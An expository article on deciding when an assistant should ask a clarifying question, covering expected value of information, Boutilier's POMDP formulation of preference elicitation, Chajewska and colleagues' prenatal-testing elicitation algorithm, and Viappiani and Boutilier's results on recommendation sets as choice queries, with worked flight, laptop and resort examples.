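# When to ask a clarifying question: weighing expected utility against the cost of asking

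## The basic calculation: what an answer gains and what a question costs

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks before acting because the request leaves open what the user wants. The assistant, which may be a person, a booking program or a language model, could instead act on its best guess. Asking takes the user's time and attention, but guessing sometimes produces the wrong result. Researchers in decision theory and artificial intelligence study this trade-off under the name preference elicitation, the process of getting from a person the preference information a decision requires. In one family of approaches, the assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its decision on average, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the time and attention the question takes.

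### The flight example

Suppose an assistant has to book a flight for a user who has named only the city and the day. Two flights still have seats. Flight A has one stop, and flight B is nonstop but costs more. The assistant cannot tell which one the user would prefer.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, laid out the parts of such a problem in a form that fits the flights well. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of sequential choice in which the true state is hidden; here the hidden state is what the user wants.) The setting is a *decision scenario*, a fixed set of available choices with known chances of each outcome. A *utility function* u gives each outcome s a number that says how good it is for the user, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The *expected utility* of a decision d is the average of those numbers,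 weighted by how likely d makes each outcome:

EU(d, u) = Σ_s Pr_d(s) · u(s)

In the flight example, each choice leads to one certain outcome, so the sum has a single term. If flight A carried a risk of a missed connection, its sum would have two terms.

The assistant does not know u, but it has a *belief* P, a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. Suppose the user is either price-minded, with probability 0.6, or time-minded, with probability 0.4.

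| | Price-minded (0.6) | Time-minded (0.4) | Expected utility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Flight B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

The expected utilities in the last column are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for A and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64 for B. An assistant that must act now should therefore book A. The maximum expected utility, here 0.68, is written MEU(P).

The averages are enough to choose a flight, because expected utility is linear in u, but they are not enough to value a question. If the assistant knew for certain that this user rated A at 0.68 and B at 0.64, it would make the same booking and no question could improve on it. A question has value here because the nearly equal averages come from two quite different possible users, each of whom would be badly served by the other's flight.

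Suppose the assistant asks whether the user cares more about the price or the travel time. This question, together with its possible answers, is a *query*. Assume for now that the answer is always right. The user says "price" with probability 0.6 and gets A, or says "travel time" with probability 0.4 and gets B. The utility is 1 in both cases, so the expected utility after the answer is 1. Without asking, it is 0.68, so the answer is worth 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. This difference is the *value of perfect information*.

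We can also calculate the same number from *regret*, the utility a decision loses compared with the best decision for the user's true utility function. Booking A causes no regret if the user is price-minded and a regret of 0.8 if the user is time-minded, so its expected regret is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The value of perfect information always equals the expected regret of the best immediate decision, which makes expected regret a quick first check. If the assistant expects to lose very little by guessing, no question about the user's preferences can be worth much, however well worded.

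Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, applied this bound in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who sells the true value of an unknown quantity, and argued that the clairvoyant's fair price is the most anyone should pay for a real experiment on that quantity. In his example, a company bidding for a contract doesn't know its own cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or its competitors' lowest bid, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that expected profit, while learning the lowest competing bid would add 27/96.

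The second unknown, the competing bid, has only twice the range of the first, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because it lets the company decide whether it wins. Similarly, an assistant can be very unsure of a detail that would hardly change what it does. Howard also found that the two pieces of information together are worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so a method that values questions one at a time can underestimate their combined value.

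### Answers that may be wrong

Users sometimes answer in haste or misread the question. A *response model* accounts for these errors by assigning a probability to each answer, given the query and the user's true utility function. Suppose both kinds of user answer correctly 90% of the time.

The user then says "price" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. By Bayes' rule, that answer raises the assistant's belief that the user is price-minded from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. The assistant books A, with an expected utility of about 0.945. The user says "travel time" with probability 0.42. That answer raises the assistant's belief that the user is time-minded from 0.4 to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and the assistant books B, with an expected utility of about 0.914. Weighting each expected utility by the probability of its answer gives 0.548 + 0.384 = 0.932. Booking without asking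 has an expected utility of 0.68, so the imperfect answer is worth 0.932 − 0.68 = 0.252.

That difference is the *expected value of information*, or EVOI: the expected utility of the best decision after the answer, minus that of the best decision now. With P_r for the belief after response r, and Pr(r | q, P) for the chance that the assistant gives beforehand to hearing r,

EVOI(q) = Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) · MEU(P_r) − MEU(P)

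An answer's value depends on its accuracy. In the flight example, an answer that is right with probability a is worth 0.68a − 0.36, as long as a is above roughly 0.53. Between 0.5 and 0.53, the answer still carries some information about the user, but hearing "travel time" doesn't change the assistant's belief enough for it to give up flight A. The answer is then worth exactly zero, because in this calculation an answer has value only if it can change a decision.

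### The rule

Every question also has a cost, c(q). Boutilier counts in it the mental burden on the user, the time the question takes, the computation needed to arrive at an answer, and leaves room for more. He treats the cost of a given question as constant for simplicity, while granting that it may reasonably depend on who the user is. This *interaction cost* has to sit on the same scale as utility. The *net value* of a question is its EVOI minus its interaction cost, and the rule follows:

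ask q if EVOI(q) > c(q); otherwise act

If the question about price and time costs 0.05, its net value is 0.252 − 0.05 = 0.202, and the assistant should ask.

A question can stop being worth asking for two reasons. One is that the assistant already knows enough. Let p be its probability that the user is price-minded, and suppose the answer would reveal the user's preference with certainty. At a cost of 0.05, the question is worth asking while p lies between about 0.083 and 0.9375. An assistant that has watched this user pick the cheapest fare on nearly every trip may well be past the upper limit, and should book without asking. The range is asymmetric because wrongly booking A does more harm (0.8) than wrongly booking B (0.6). The confidence needed to act without asking therefore depends on which mistake the assistant would be making.

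The other reason is that little is at stake. If we divide all the utilities in the table by ten and leave the question's cost at 0.05, flight A is still the better guess by the same proportion, and the assistant is just as uncertain as before. But the imperfect answer is now worth 0.0252 and even a perfect one only 0.032. Both are less than the question's cost, so the assistant should act without asking. The rule is therefore only as good as the exchange rate between the utility of the choice and the bother of answering, and finding that rate is a separate problem.

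The rule makes two simplifications. It is *myopic*, meaning that it values each question as if it were the last one before the decision, so it can overlook questions that are useful only in combination. It also subtracts the cost from the utility, which assumes that the two are additive. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two definitions that this assumption treats as the same. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) measured the value of information by the expected increase in utility, while Howard (1967) measured it by the buying price, the most that a decision-maker should pay for it. If each unit of the price always reduces utility by the same amount, the two definitions agree on whether to buy. If the tenth interruption of the day is worse than the first, the assistant cannot use one fixed price per question and has to calculate the utility of each outcome with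 the interruption included.

The comparison carries over almost unchanged to assistants built on language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that asks if and only if the cost-adjusted value of asking is higher than the value of acting at once. The user can set the costs of reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action. The paper uses "value of information" slightly differently, to mean the whole expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the expected reward of acting now. That subtraction happens when the system compares asking with acting, so its rule is equivalent to the one above when the assistant's action ends the exchange.

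### Why free information does not hurt

In the cases above, EVOI was positive whenever the answer could change the booking and zero otherwise. A three-step proof shows that it can never be negative if the conditions below hold.

First, take any one decision and suppose that the assistant will stick to it whatever the user says. Its expected utility, averaged over the possible answers, is then the same as its expected utility now. In the flight example, booking A regardless yields 0.548 from the cases where the user says "price" and 0.132 from those where the user says "travel time", and the sum is the original 0.68. Second, once an answer is in, the assistant is free to pick whichever decision is best under its new belief, and this is at least as good as the decision it would have made before. After "travel time" it switches to B and gets 0.384 from those cases instead of 0.132. Third, average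 over the answers. Each term is at least as large as it would have been without the freedom to switch, so the average is too. In symbols, with d* for the best decision now,

Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) · MEU(P_r) ≥ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) · EU(d*, P_r) = EU(d*, P) = MEU(P)

The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the average. The two are equal only when d* is still a best choice after every answer the user might give.

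Philosophers usually credit the result to the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in a 1967 publication that a coherent agent in L. J. Savage's decision theory always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Torsell finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Another forerunner is a note by Frank Ramsey, unpublished for decades, which contains a proof that free knowledge raises expected utility (Ramsey 1990, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*).

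The proof guarantees only that asking helps in expectation, so a question can still make a particular case worse. In 6% of cases, a price-minded user says "travel time" by mistake and ends up on flight B, with a utility of 0.4 instead of 1. The gains outweigh such losses on average, but that average is taken under the assistant's own belief and response model, and the guarantee no longer holds if those are wrong. Suppose the assistant assumes the answer is right 90% of the time when in fact the user answers at random. It will follow the answer anyway, and its true average utility will be 0.66, below the 0.68 it would have had by booking A without asking.

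Good's theorem also requires that asking change neither the options nor the utilities of their outcomes. If the last cheap seat on flight A may sell while the user is in a meeting, the assistant is choosing between A now and perhaps only B later. Even then, if the user would give a perfect answer, booking without asking is better only when the chance of losing the seat exceeds about 0.89. Asking can also make both flights worth less, for example if the assistant spoils a surprise by asking aloud whether the anniversary trip should be nonstop while the user's partner is in the room. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion false as a general claim and looks for the fault in the presuppositions of the proof. This objection is weaker for clarifying questions than it sounds, because one can often include such side effects in the interaction cost, provided someone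 thinks of them beforehand.

Good's argument also assumes that the agent learns something for certain. This assumption holds even when the user is error-prone, because the assistant knows for certain that it heard the word "price", and the response model accounts for the chance that the user said it by mistake. The assumption fails on a bad telephone line, where the assistant is unsure what the user said. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended Good's result to that case for agents who use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence.

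### Why preferences are harder to ask about than facts

The calculation so far would apply equally well to drilling for oil. Raiffa and Schlaifer had statistical experiments in mind, and Howard had contracts and laboratories. In those cases the unknown is a fact about the world, and the decision-maker knows what each outcome would be worth. With a clarifying question, the unknown is the user's utility function. The assistant may know everything about the flights except how much the user values each one.

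Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, explain why utilities are harder to obtain than probabilities. Probabilities can come from experts or data, and one set may serve everybody. Utilities differ between people, so the work starts again with each user. People also find questions about their own utilities hard and tiring. They need training beforehand, a significant share still give inconsistent answers, and different methods of asking produce very different results for the same person. The paper's application is prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the outcomes combine such things as the type of test, its result, and the chance of a later pregnancy. Even without the impossible and very unlikely combinations, there were more than 70 outcomes. Clinics had often given up on asking and recommended testing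 to all women above 35, in effect using one utility function for everyone.

The classical way to assign a utility to an outcome is the *standard gamble*. The questioner fixes a best outcome, with utility 1, and a worst one, with utility 0. The user then chooses between a third outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. At the value of l where the user has no preference between the two, the third outcome's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is l × 1 + (1 − l) × 0 = l. In a medical version given by Chajewska and colleagues, the user imagines having a condition that limits what they can do, and is asked whether they would take a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise kills them painlessly. The questioner repeats this with other probabilities until the answer changes.

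The method also shows what the numbers in the flight table mean. If the worst outcome is an expensive overnight journey with two changes, a time-minded user who rates flight A at 0.2 is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of the nonstop flight and an 80% chance of that journey. If the worst outcome were instead missing the trip altogether, hardly anyone would accept an 80% risk of it to avoid one stop, so both flights would move close to 1 and the gap between them would shrink. The user's preferences would be the same, but a question's cost would have to be restated on the new scale before it could be compared with the gap.

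A related difficulty is that the assistant got 0.68 by averaging the utilities of a price-minded user and a time-minded one, as if a utility of 1 meant as much to one as to the other. If the time-minded user had twice as much at stake, the same belief would favour flight B. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that such averages need some calibration between utility functions, and suggests that worried readers think of the numbers as money.

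Standard-gamble answers are also noisy. Chajewska and colleagues note that people make most of their errors when the odds offered are close to their point of indifference. The order in which the questioner presents the probabilities affects the final number too. Boutilier gives each type of query a fixed error rate to keep the presentation simple, so his response model will overstate how much an assistant learns from answers near the point of indifference.

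The approach is still workable because an assistant rarely needs the whole utility function. It can ignore outcomes that cannot occur in the present scenario, and many of the others affect the decision too little to justify a question. To book the flight, the assistant only needs to know whether the probability that the user is price-minded is more or less than 4/7, given the utilities above.

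## Asking the single question with the highest expected value

To apply the rule to a real decision, an assistant needs an initial belief about the user and a way to search through all the questions it could ask. Chajewska and colleagues supplied both for prenatal testing. Two years later, Boutilier wrote that researchers had generally neglected the trade-off between the effort of asking and the quality of the decision, and called their work the main exception.

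They treated a patient's utility function as a random variable whose distribution can be learned from earlier patients. Many medical centres already have suitable data, because they collect utility functions to judge whether new treatments are worth their cost. This distribution, or *prior*, is the assistant's belief about a new patient until she answers her first question.

The patient first chooses between chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis and no test, then decides, knowing any test result, whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests look for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. CVS has a higher risk of miscarriage but is more accurate and can be done earlier. A *strategy* specifies both decisions in advance, including what to do after each possible result.

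The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current belief.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending that strategy now. If it is below a threshold fixed beforehand, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the standard-gamble query with the highest EVOI and ask it.
4. Update the belief on the answer and return to step 1.

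The first step is easy because the assistant needs only averages to choose a strategy, as it did for the flights. It can put the mean utility of each outcome into an ordinary decision tree and solve the tree as if those means were the patient's own utilities.

The loss in step 2 is the expected regret of the recommendation. The algorithm estimates it by drawing utility functions at random from the belief, because an exact calculation would require working out, for every strategy, which utility functions make it the best one. For each draw, the algorithm finds the best strategy for a patient with that utility function and computes how much utility she would lose by following the recommendation instead. It then averages these losses over all the draws. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives the number of draws needed for a given accuracy.

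In step 3, each query consists of an outcome and a lottery probability s. If the patient prefers getting the outcome for certain to taking the lottery, its utility to her is at least s, and the assistant discards every utility function that puts it lower. The algorithm only needs enough information to choose a strategy, so it often moves to another outcome after a single question instead of varying s until the patient is indifferent.

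### Which lottery to offer

The probability s can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible queries about each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the assistant has to check only a few.

Suppose flight B is worth 0.6 to the user, and the utility of flight A is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average for A is 0.5, so if the assistant doesn't ask, it books B. Suppose it instead asks the user to choose between flight A for certain and a lottery with probability s of the best outcome. With s = 0.5, the user prefers A half the time. In those cases A's average utility is 0.75, which beats B by 0.15, so the EVOI is 0.075. With s = 0.8, the user prefers A a fifth of the time and the EVOI is 0.06. The EVOI is highest, at 0.08, when s = 0.6, the utility at which the two flights tie.

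Any other s sends some users to the wrong flight. If s is 0.5, a user who rates A at 0.55 ends up on A but would have been better off on B. If s is 0.8, a user who rates A at 0.7 ends up on B even though A was better for them. Setting s at the tie prevents both mistakes.

The general proof works in the same way. If we hold the other utilities at their means, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line in the utility being queried. Each of the two possible answers leads the assistant to adopt a strategy, and moving s to the point where those strategies' lines cross can never lower the value of the query. The assistant therefore has to check only crossing points. If k strategies are each best for some value of the queried utility, there are fewer than 2k candidates for s. The number k is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, even though the total number of strategies grows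 exponentially with the size of the tree.

The straight lines depend on the utilities of different outcomes being independent, or at least on the mean of each changing linearly with the others. A woman's utilities for two outcomes that both involve a child with Down's syndrome are probably correlated, and after a few answers the linear relation no longer holds exactly. Chajewska and colleagues therefore approximate the belief when they choose a question, but use the correct belief to decide when to stop. A poor approximation can waste a question, but it doesn't directly cause the assistant to stop too early.

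### Results for 51 patients

The data were 51 utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. Chajewska and colleagues learned the prior from four fifths of these functions, tested the algorithm on the remaining fifth in place of live patients, and rotated the groups. They did this separately for every maternal age because the chance of an abnormality rises with age.

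| | Looser loss threshold | Tighter loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, by age | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss, by age | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are short interviews for a model with 108 outcomes, counting the unrealistic ones. But the threshold limits only the expected loss. At the looser setting, at least one woman would have been recommended a strategy that scored 0.28 lower than her best one on the scale from 0 to 1.

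The comparison method, from *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), assigned each new user to a group of earlier users with similar utility functions. The newer algorithm asked far fewer questions. Its loss was about the same as the older method's at the looser threshold and much lower at the tighter one. Chajewska and colleagues did not test the newer algorithm's prior with randomly chosen questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in questions comes from choosing them by EVOI and how much from having a prior.

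The algorithm also treats every answer as correct. If a patient makes a mistake, the algorithm discards her true utility function, and no later answer can bring it back. Chajewska and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that their questions are usually easy, because they stay away from the error-prone region around the point of indifference. The first question was on average 0.41 away from that point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. Over 20 questions the average distance was 0.21. The questions keep this distance because the algorithm picks s according to where the recommendation would change, which usually isn't where the patient is indifferent.

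### A loss threshold is not a price per question

The algorithm stops when the remaining expected loss is small enough, without comparing the EVOI of the next question with the patient's burden of answering it. This is practical because a clinic can set a standard for its recommendations without deciding how much utility a minute of a patient's time is worth. But the algorithm can stop earlier or later than it would if it made that comparison.

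In the flight example with the price-minded and time-minded users, where answers are right 90% of the time, a user who says "price" is price-minded with probability of about 0.93, and the expected loss from booking flight A is 0.055. That exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the assistant must ask again. If it asks another question of the same kind, with an independent chance of error, and the user says "travel time", the two answers cancel out, the probability returns to 0.6, and flight A is still the better choice. If the user says "price" again, the assistant books A with more confidence. Neither answer changes the booking, so the EVOI is zero and a rule that subtracts any cost of asking would stop.

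The threshold rule can also end questioning too soon, when the remaining expected loss is just under the threshold but a nearly effortless question would remove it. No question can be worth more than the expected loss, and a real one may be worth less.

Chajewska and colleagues note that the costs of asking would be easy to add. A question near the indifference point takes more thought, and a second question in a row about the same outcome takes less than one that returns to an outcome discussed earlier. These costs would affect both which question to ask and when to stop. They acknowledge that the method would still be myopic with costs included.

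### Asking the user to pick from a shortlist

Standard gambles make users think about lotteries, often over outcomes they will never face. With a *choice query*, an assistant instead shows the user a few available options and asks which one they prefer. The same list can also serve as a set of recommendations. These two purposes might seem to conflict, since a good recommendation relies on what the assistant already knows, while a good question gets information it lacks.

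Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that under very general assumptions, a system doesn't have to choose between recommending good options and asking a useful question. If users always pick the option that is best for them, the best set of k options to recommend is also the choice query of size k with the highest expected value of information (EVOI).

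The proof compares two values of a set of options: its value as a shortlist, which is the expected utility of whichever option the user picks, and its value as a query, which is the expected utility of the assistant's best recommendation after hearing the pick. The query value is never lower, because the assistant can always recommend the option the user picked and can sometimes find a better one outside the set.

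For any query, the recommendations the assistant would make after each possible answer form a shortlist. A user who chooses directly from this shortlist does at least as well as one who answers the query and takes the assistant's recommendation, so the shortlist is worth at least as much as the query. The best shortlist is therefore worth at least as much as the best query. Its value as a query is no lower than its value as a shortlist, so it is also a best query.

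A later and longer article, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), illustrates the result with Price and Messinger's example of four laptops. The user is equally likely to be a video editor who cares only about processor speed or an executive traveller who cares only about battery life.

| Laptop | Video editor (0.5) | Executive traveller (0.5) | Expected utility |
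|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |

A system that shows the two laptops with the highest expected utility will show 2 and 3, and either kind of user gets a utility of 0.6. If it shows 1 and 4, either kind gets 1. The two pairs are equally good questions, each with an EVOI of 0.45, because the user's choice from either pair reveals which kind of user this is. Every best shortlist is also a best question, but laptops 2 and 3 are a best question that makes a poor shortlist.

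It follows that the assistant never needs to ask about invented options, since some set of available ones does at least as well. If it can ask only one choice query, it should show the best shortlist and carry out whatever the user picks. Because every list contains good recommendations, users can stop whenever they have had enough, so the assistant doesn't have to estimate the cost of the next question. However, the theorem covers only choice queries of a given size. It doesn't show that picking from a list is better than a plain question such as "Do you care more about price or travel time?", which may take less effort to answer.

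### Building the list one option at a time

Finding the best shortlist exactly is still slow when there are many options. A *greedy* method starts with the option that has the highest expected utility and repeatedly adds whichever option raises the list's value most. When choices are error-free, each addition is worth less the longer the list already is. Viappiani and Boutilier use this property to show that the greedy list achieves at least 75% of the best possible value for pairs and at least 63% for lists of any length. In the laptop example, the greedy method takes laptop 2 or 3 first and reaches a value of 0.8, compared with the best possible value of 1.

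That percentage refers to the total expected utility after the answer. To justify asking, the improvement over acting immediately must outweigh the interaction cost, and for pairs the same reasoning guarantees only half of the best possible improvement. The greedy method starts with the option the assistant would have chosen without asking. Adding both members of the best pair to that option would achieve the full improvement, so adding one of them must achieve at least half.

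The greedy method is much faster than the direct search for the best query or the exact search for the best shortlist. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, timed all three on two collections of options. With 187 options, the direct search took 1,815 seconds, the exact shortlist search 405 seconds, and the greedy method 1.02 seconds. With 506 options, they took two weeks, two days and 0.93 seconds respectively.

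An even faster method, *query iteration*, took 0.15 and 0.05 seconds. It repeats the step from the proof, replacing each option on the list with the best recommendation for a user who would pick it, until the list stops improving. Query iteration may not find the best list, and its result depends on the starting list. In most of the simulations, the assistant found the user's best option after only a few queries. The users were simulated, with known utility functions, so the result doesn't show how people would cope with the lists.

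### When users pick the wrong option

Whether the best shortlist is still the best question depends on the kind of mistakes users make. If every option except the user's favourite has the same small chance of being picked by mistake, the best shortlist is still the best question. However, it may have fewer than k options, because each extra option is another one the user could pick by mistake. The guarantee for fast selection also weakens, to an average of at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best value, using a randomised version of the greedy method.

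The *logistic* response model assumes, more realistically, that people confuse options they value almost equally but rarely confuse a good option with a terrible one. The chance of a mistake between two options depends on the difference in their utilities multiplied by γ, which measures how reliably the user chooses. With γ = 3, a user choosing between options worth 1 and 0.99 is wrong about 49% of the time but loses only 0.005 on average. Between options worth 1 and 0, the user is wrong about 5% of the time and loses 0.047 on average. The average loss is largest in the intermediate case, with options worth 0.66 and 0.33, where the user is wrong 27% of the time and loses 0.089 on average.

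For pairs, the average loss from such mistakes is at most about 0.279/γ. Viappiani and Boutilier use this limit to show that the best shortlist is worth at most that much less than the best query, so the gap is at most 0.028 when γ = 10. In one of their examples, which has five options, the same pair is both the best shortlist and the best question whether answers are error-free or γ = 10. Its EVOI is 0.124 in the first case and 0.112 in the second.

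With γ = 1, the equivalence fails in the same example. The best question has an EVOI of 0.020, while the best shortlist, a different pair, has an EVOI of only 0.005. The theoretical limit of 0.279 doesn't help here because it exceeds the EVOI of any pair even with perfect answers. But γ = 1 is an extreme assumption, under which a user offered a perfect option and a worthless one takes the worthless one 27% of the time. For users who choose with reasonable care, the shortlist result largely holds.

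### Users who are unlike the population

All these calculations start from a prior, and Viappiani and Boutilier concede that priors are often hard to acquire and sometimes unavailable. Chajewska and colleagues had one because another research group had already interviewed 51 women. But the sample was too small for them to learn how the utilities of different outcomes are correlated, so they treated them as independent. They also used the same 51 utility functions for every age, which assumes that women of 20 and 45 have the same preferences about pregnancy.

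A prior from the wrong population can do more harm than a vague one. Suppose a travel assistant learned its prior from business travellers, 95% of whom are time-minded. With the utilities from the flight example, it books the nonstop flight B at an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If the cost of asking is 0.05, it doesn't ask. That policy is right on average for business travellers, although the price-minded 5% lose 0.6 on every trip. If students then start using the assistant and 70% of them are price-minded, their average loss is 0.42, but the assistant still computes 0.03 and doesn't ask.

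Asking once might not help either. If the assistant assumes that answers are right 90% of the time and a student says "price", its belief that the student is price-minded rises only from 0.05 to 0.32. It needs a probability of 0.57 to switch flights, so it still books the expensive one. The algorithm for prenatal testing would not override an answer because it treats answers as certain, but a misplaced prior could still make it stop before asking the question that mattered.

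Estimating the loss by sampling would not reveal the problem either, since the sampled utility functions come from the same belief. In the prenatal experiment, the predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, and Chajewska and colleagues take this as a sign that their algorithm is safe from stopping too early. This is good evidence for patients like those in the database, but the women in each test group came from the same study as the women who supplied the prior, so the experiment could not show how well the algorithm works for a patient from elsewhere.

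One remedy they suggest is to let the prior depend on facts about the person. Practitioners had noticed, for example, that a woman who personally knows a child with Down's syndrome is more likely to give a low rating to outcomes that involve such a child. A factual question is much easier to answer than a standard gamble, and the answer could help the assistant choose a more suitable prior before it asks about utilities. This works only if the earlier study recorded the same fact about its patients and included enough of them to learn from.

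## Planning a whole sequence of questions

The methods described so far are myopic, meaning that they value each question only by what its own answer would change. An assistant that uses them may never ask a first question whose answer is useful only in combination with later answers. Boutilier therefore treated the whole conversation as one decision problem, in which a question's value includes the value of the later questions it makes worth asking.

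He granted that Chajewska and colleagues could extend their algorithm to look several questions ahead, but it would have to search while the patient waits, and only for the prior it started from. Solving a POMDP gives a *policy*, which assigns a question or a decision to every possible belief, and the heavy computation is done before the first user arrives.

### The parts of the model

- The hidden state is the user's utility function u. It never changes during the conversation, so a question affects only what the assistant believes.
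- The actions are the queries and the final decisions.
- A query q costs c(q) and brings an answer with the probabilities in the response model.
- A decision d ends the process and pays EU(d, u), its expected utility under the user's true utility function.

The assistant can't see u, so it has to act on its belief P. Let V(P) be the total it can expect from belief P onwards if it makes the best choice at every step. Then

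V(P) = max { MEU(P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r) ] }

The first term is the value of deciding now. The second is the value of asking the best question and continuing optimally from the belief that results from the answer. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Boutilier includes it because the conversation has no fixed length. His paper adds c(q), so a cost must be entered as a negative reward, whereas the equation above subtracts a positive c(q).

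If we replace V on the right-hand side with MEU and set γ to 1, we get back the one-step rule, under which the assistant asks if EVOI(q) > c(q). MEU(P_r) is the expected utility if the assistant must decide after the answer, while V(P_r) includes the option of asking again. The equation also removes the need for a separate loss threshold, since the assistant stops asking as soon as deciding is worth more than any question.

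Boutilier assumes that question costs are constant, that utility scales are comparable, and that the choices and their effects are fixed and known, though he considers it straightforward to extend the model to several decision scenarios. He leaves changing preferences and response models learned from data to future work. He also assumes that the assistant serves the user. If a seller used the same model to predict what someone will buy and maximise its own profit, the user would have a reason to conceal their preferences.

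### An example where one answer is worth nothing

Boutilier constructed a problem with seven outcomes and seven decisions to show how a myopic assistant fails. Suppose six resorts lie around a lake, and a travel company sells six packages. Each package sends the customer to one of two neighbouring resorts, chosen by a coin toss. The seventh option is a city hotel, with an average utility of 0.75. The user likes two neighbouring resorts, at an average utility of 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, at an average of 0.05 each. The assistant considers each of the six neighbouring pairs equally likely to be the one the user likes.

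Each resort has a 1/3 chance of being in the liked pair, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.35. Every package is therefore worth 0.35, and an assistant that must act now books the hotel.

Suppose the assistant first asks whether the user would prefer resort 6 for certain to a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome, and that answers are always right. If the user says yes, the liked pair is either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. The package to resorts 5 and 6 is worth 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which averages 0.725, still less than the hotel's 0.75. If the user says no, four pairs remain and the best package is worth only 0.5. The assistant books the hotel either way, so the EVOI is zero, and by symmetry the same holds for the other five resorts. Changing the lottery doesn't help, because even learning that the user rates resort 6 at 1 would raise the package's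 value only to 0.75, which ties with the hotel. Since none of these questions has a positive EVOI, a myopic assistant asks nothing.

A planner can ask about resort 6 first. If the user likes it, asking about resort 5 settles the pair. If not, asking about resort 4 and then resort 3 settles it. This takes two questions a third of the time and three otherwise, or about 2.7 on average, and ends with a package worth 0.95, which is 0.20 more than the hotel. Boutilier sets the cost at 0.02 per question, so the questions cost about 0.05 and the net gain is about 0.15.

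At the same cost per question, the example works for any hotel value between about 0.67 and 0.90, not just 0.75. Under the one-step rule, asking isn't worthwhile once the hotel is worth more than about 0.67, but the full sequence of questions is worthwhile until the value reaches about 0.90.

However, this arithmetic omits discounting and the 3% error rate that Boutilier gave the answers. With the errors included, an assistant that follows the same sequence and treats every answer as correct gains about 0.10. Discounting can reduce the gain more than errors do. Boutilier states a discount factor, 0.95, only for another experiment. If we apply it to the resorts, the gain without errors shrinks to about 0.03, and with errors the sequence does slightly worse than booking the hotel at once. Even a γ chosen for mathematical convenience therefore penalizes each question. A 5% discount on a final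 utility of 0.95 removes almost 0.05 per question, more than twice the stated cost of asking.

### Beliefs and values when utilities are continuous

Standard POMDP solvers require a finite number of hidden states. The value of a fixed plan is then a sum of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so a solver can store each plan as a short list of numbers and pick the best plan for any belief. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which for n outcomes can be any point in an n-dimensional cube, so there are infinitely many states. The queries are continuous too, because a standard gamble can use any lottery probability l. Boutilier found no convenient closed form for the value function, so he approximated it.

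In his experiments the belief is a mixture of boxes. Each box has a lower and an upper limit for every outcome's utility, and all points inside it are equally likely. The belief about the resorts consists of six boxes, one for each pair. An answer cuts a box in two at l and changes the weights of the parts. Suppose an outcome's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the user says it is at least 0.5. With a 3% error rate, the part above 0.5 goes from 67% of the probability to 98.5%, and the part below keeps the rest. This update is exact, but every question can double the number of boxes, so the program drops those with little weight.

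The program estimates the value of asking by fitting one quadratic function per outcome, which takes the limits of a box and the lottery probability l as inputs. During training, the program picks a box and a question, computes the right-hand side of the value equation from its current estimates, and adjusts the quadratic towards the result. It starts with cases where a decision must follow the answer, because it can compute those values exactly. A numerical optimiser then finds the best l for each outcome.

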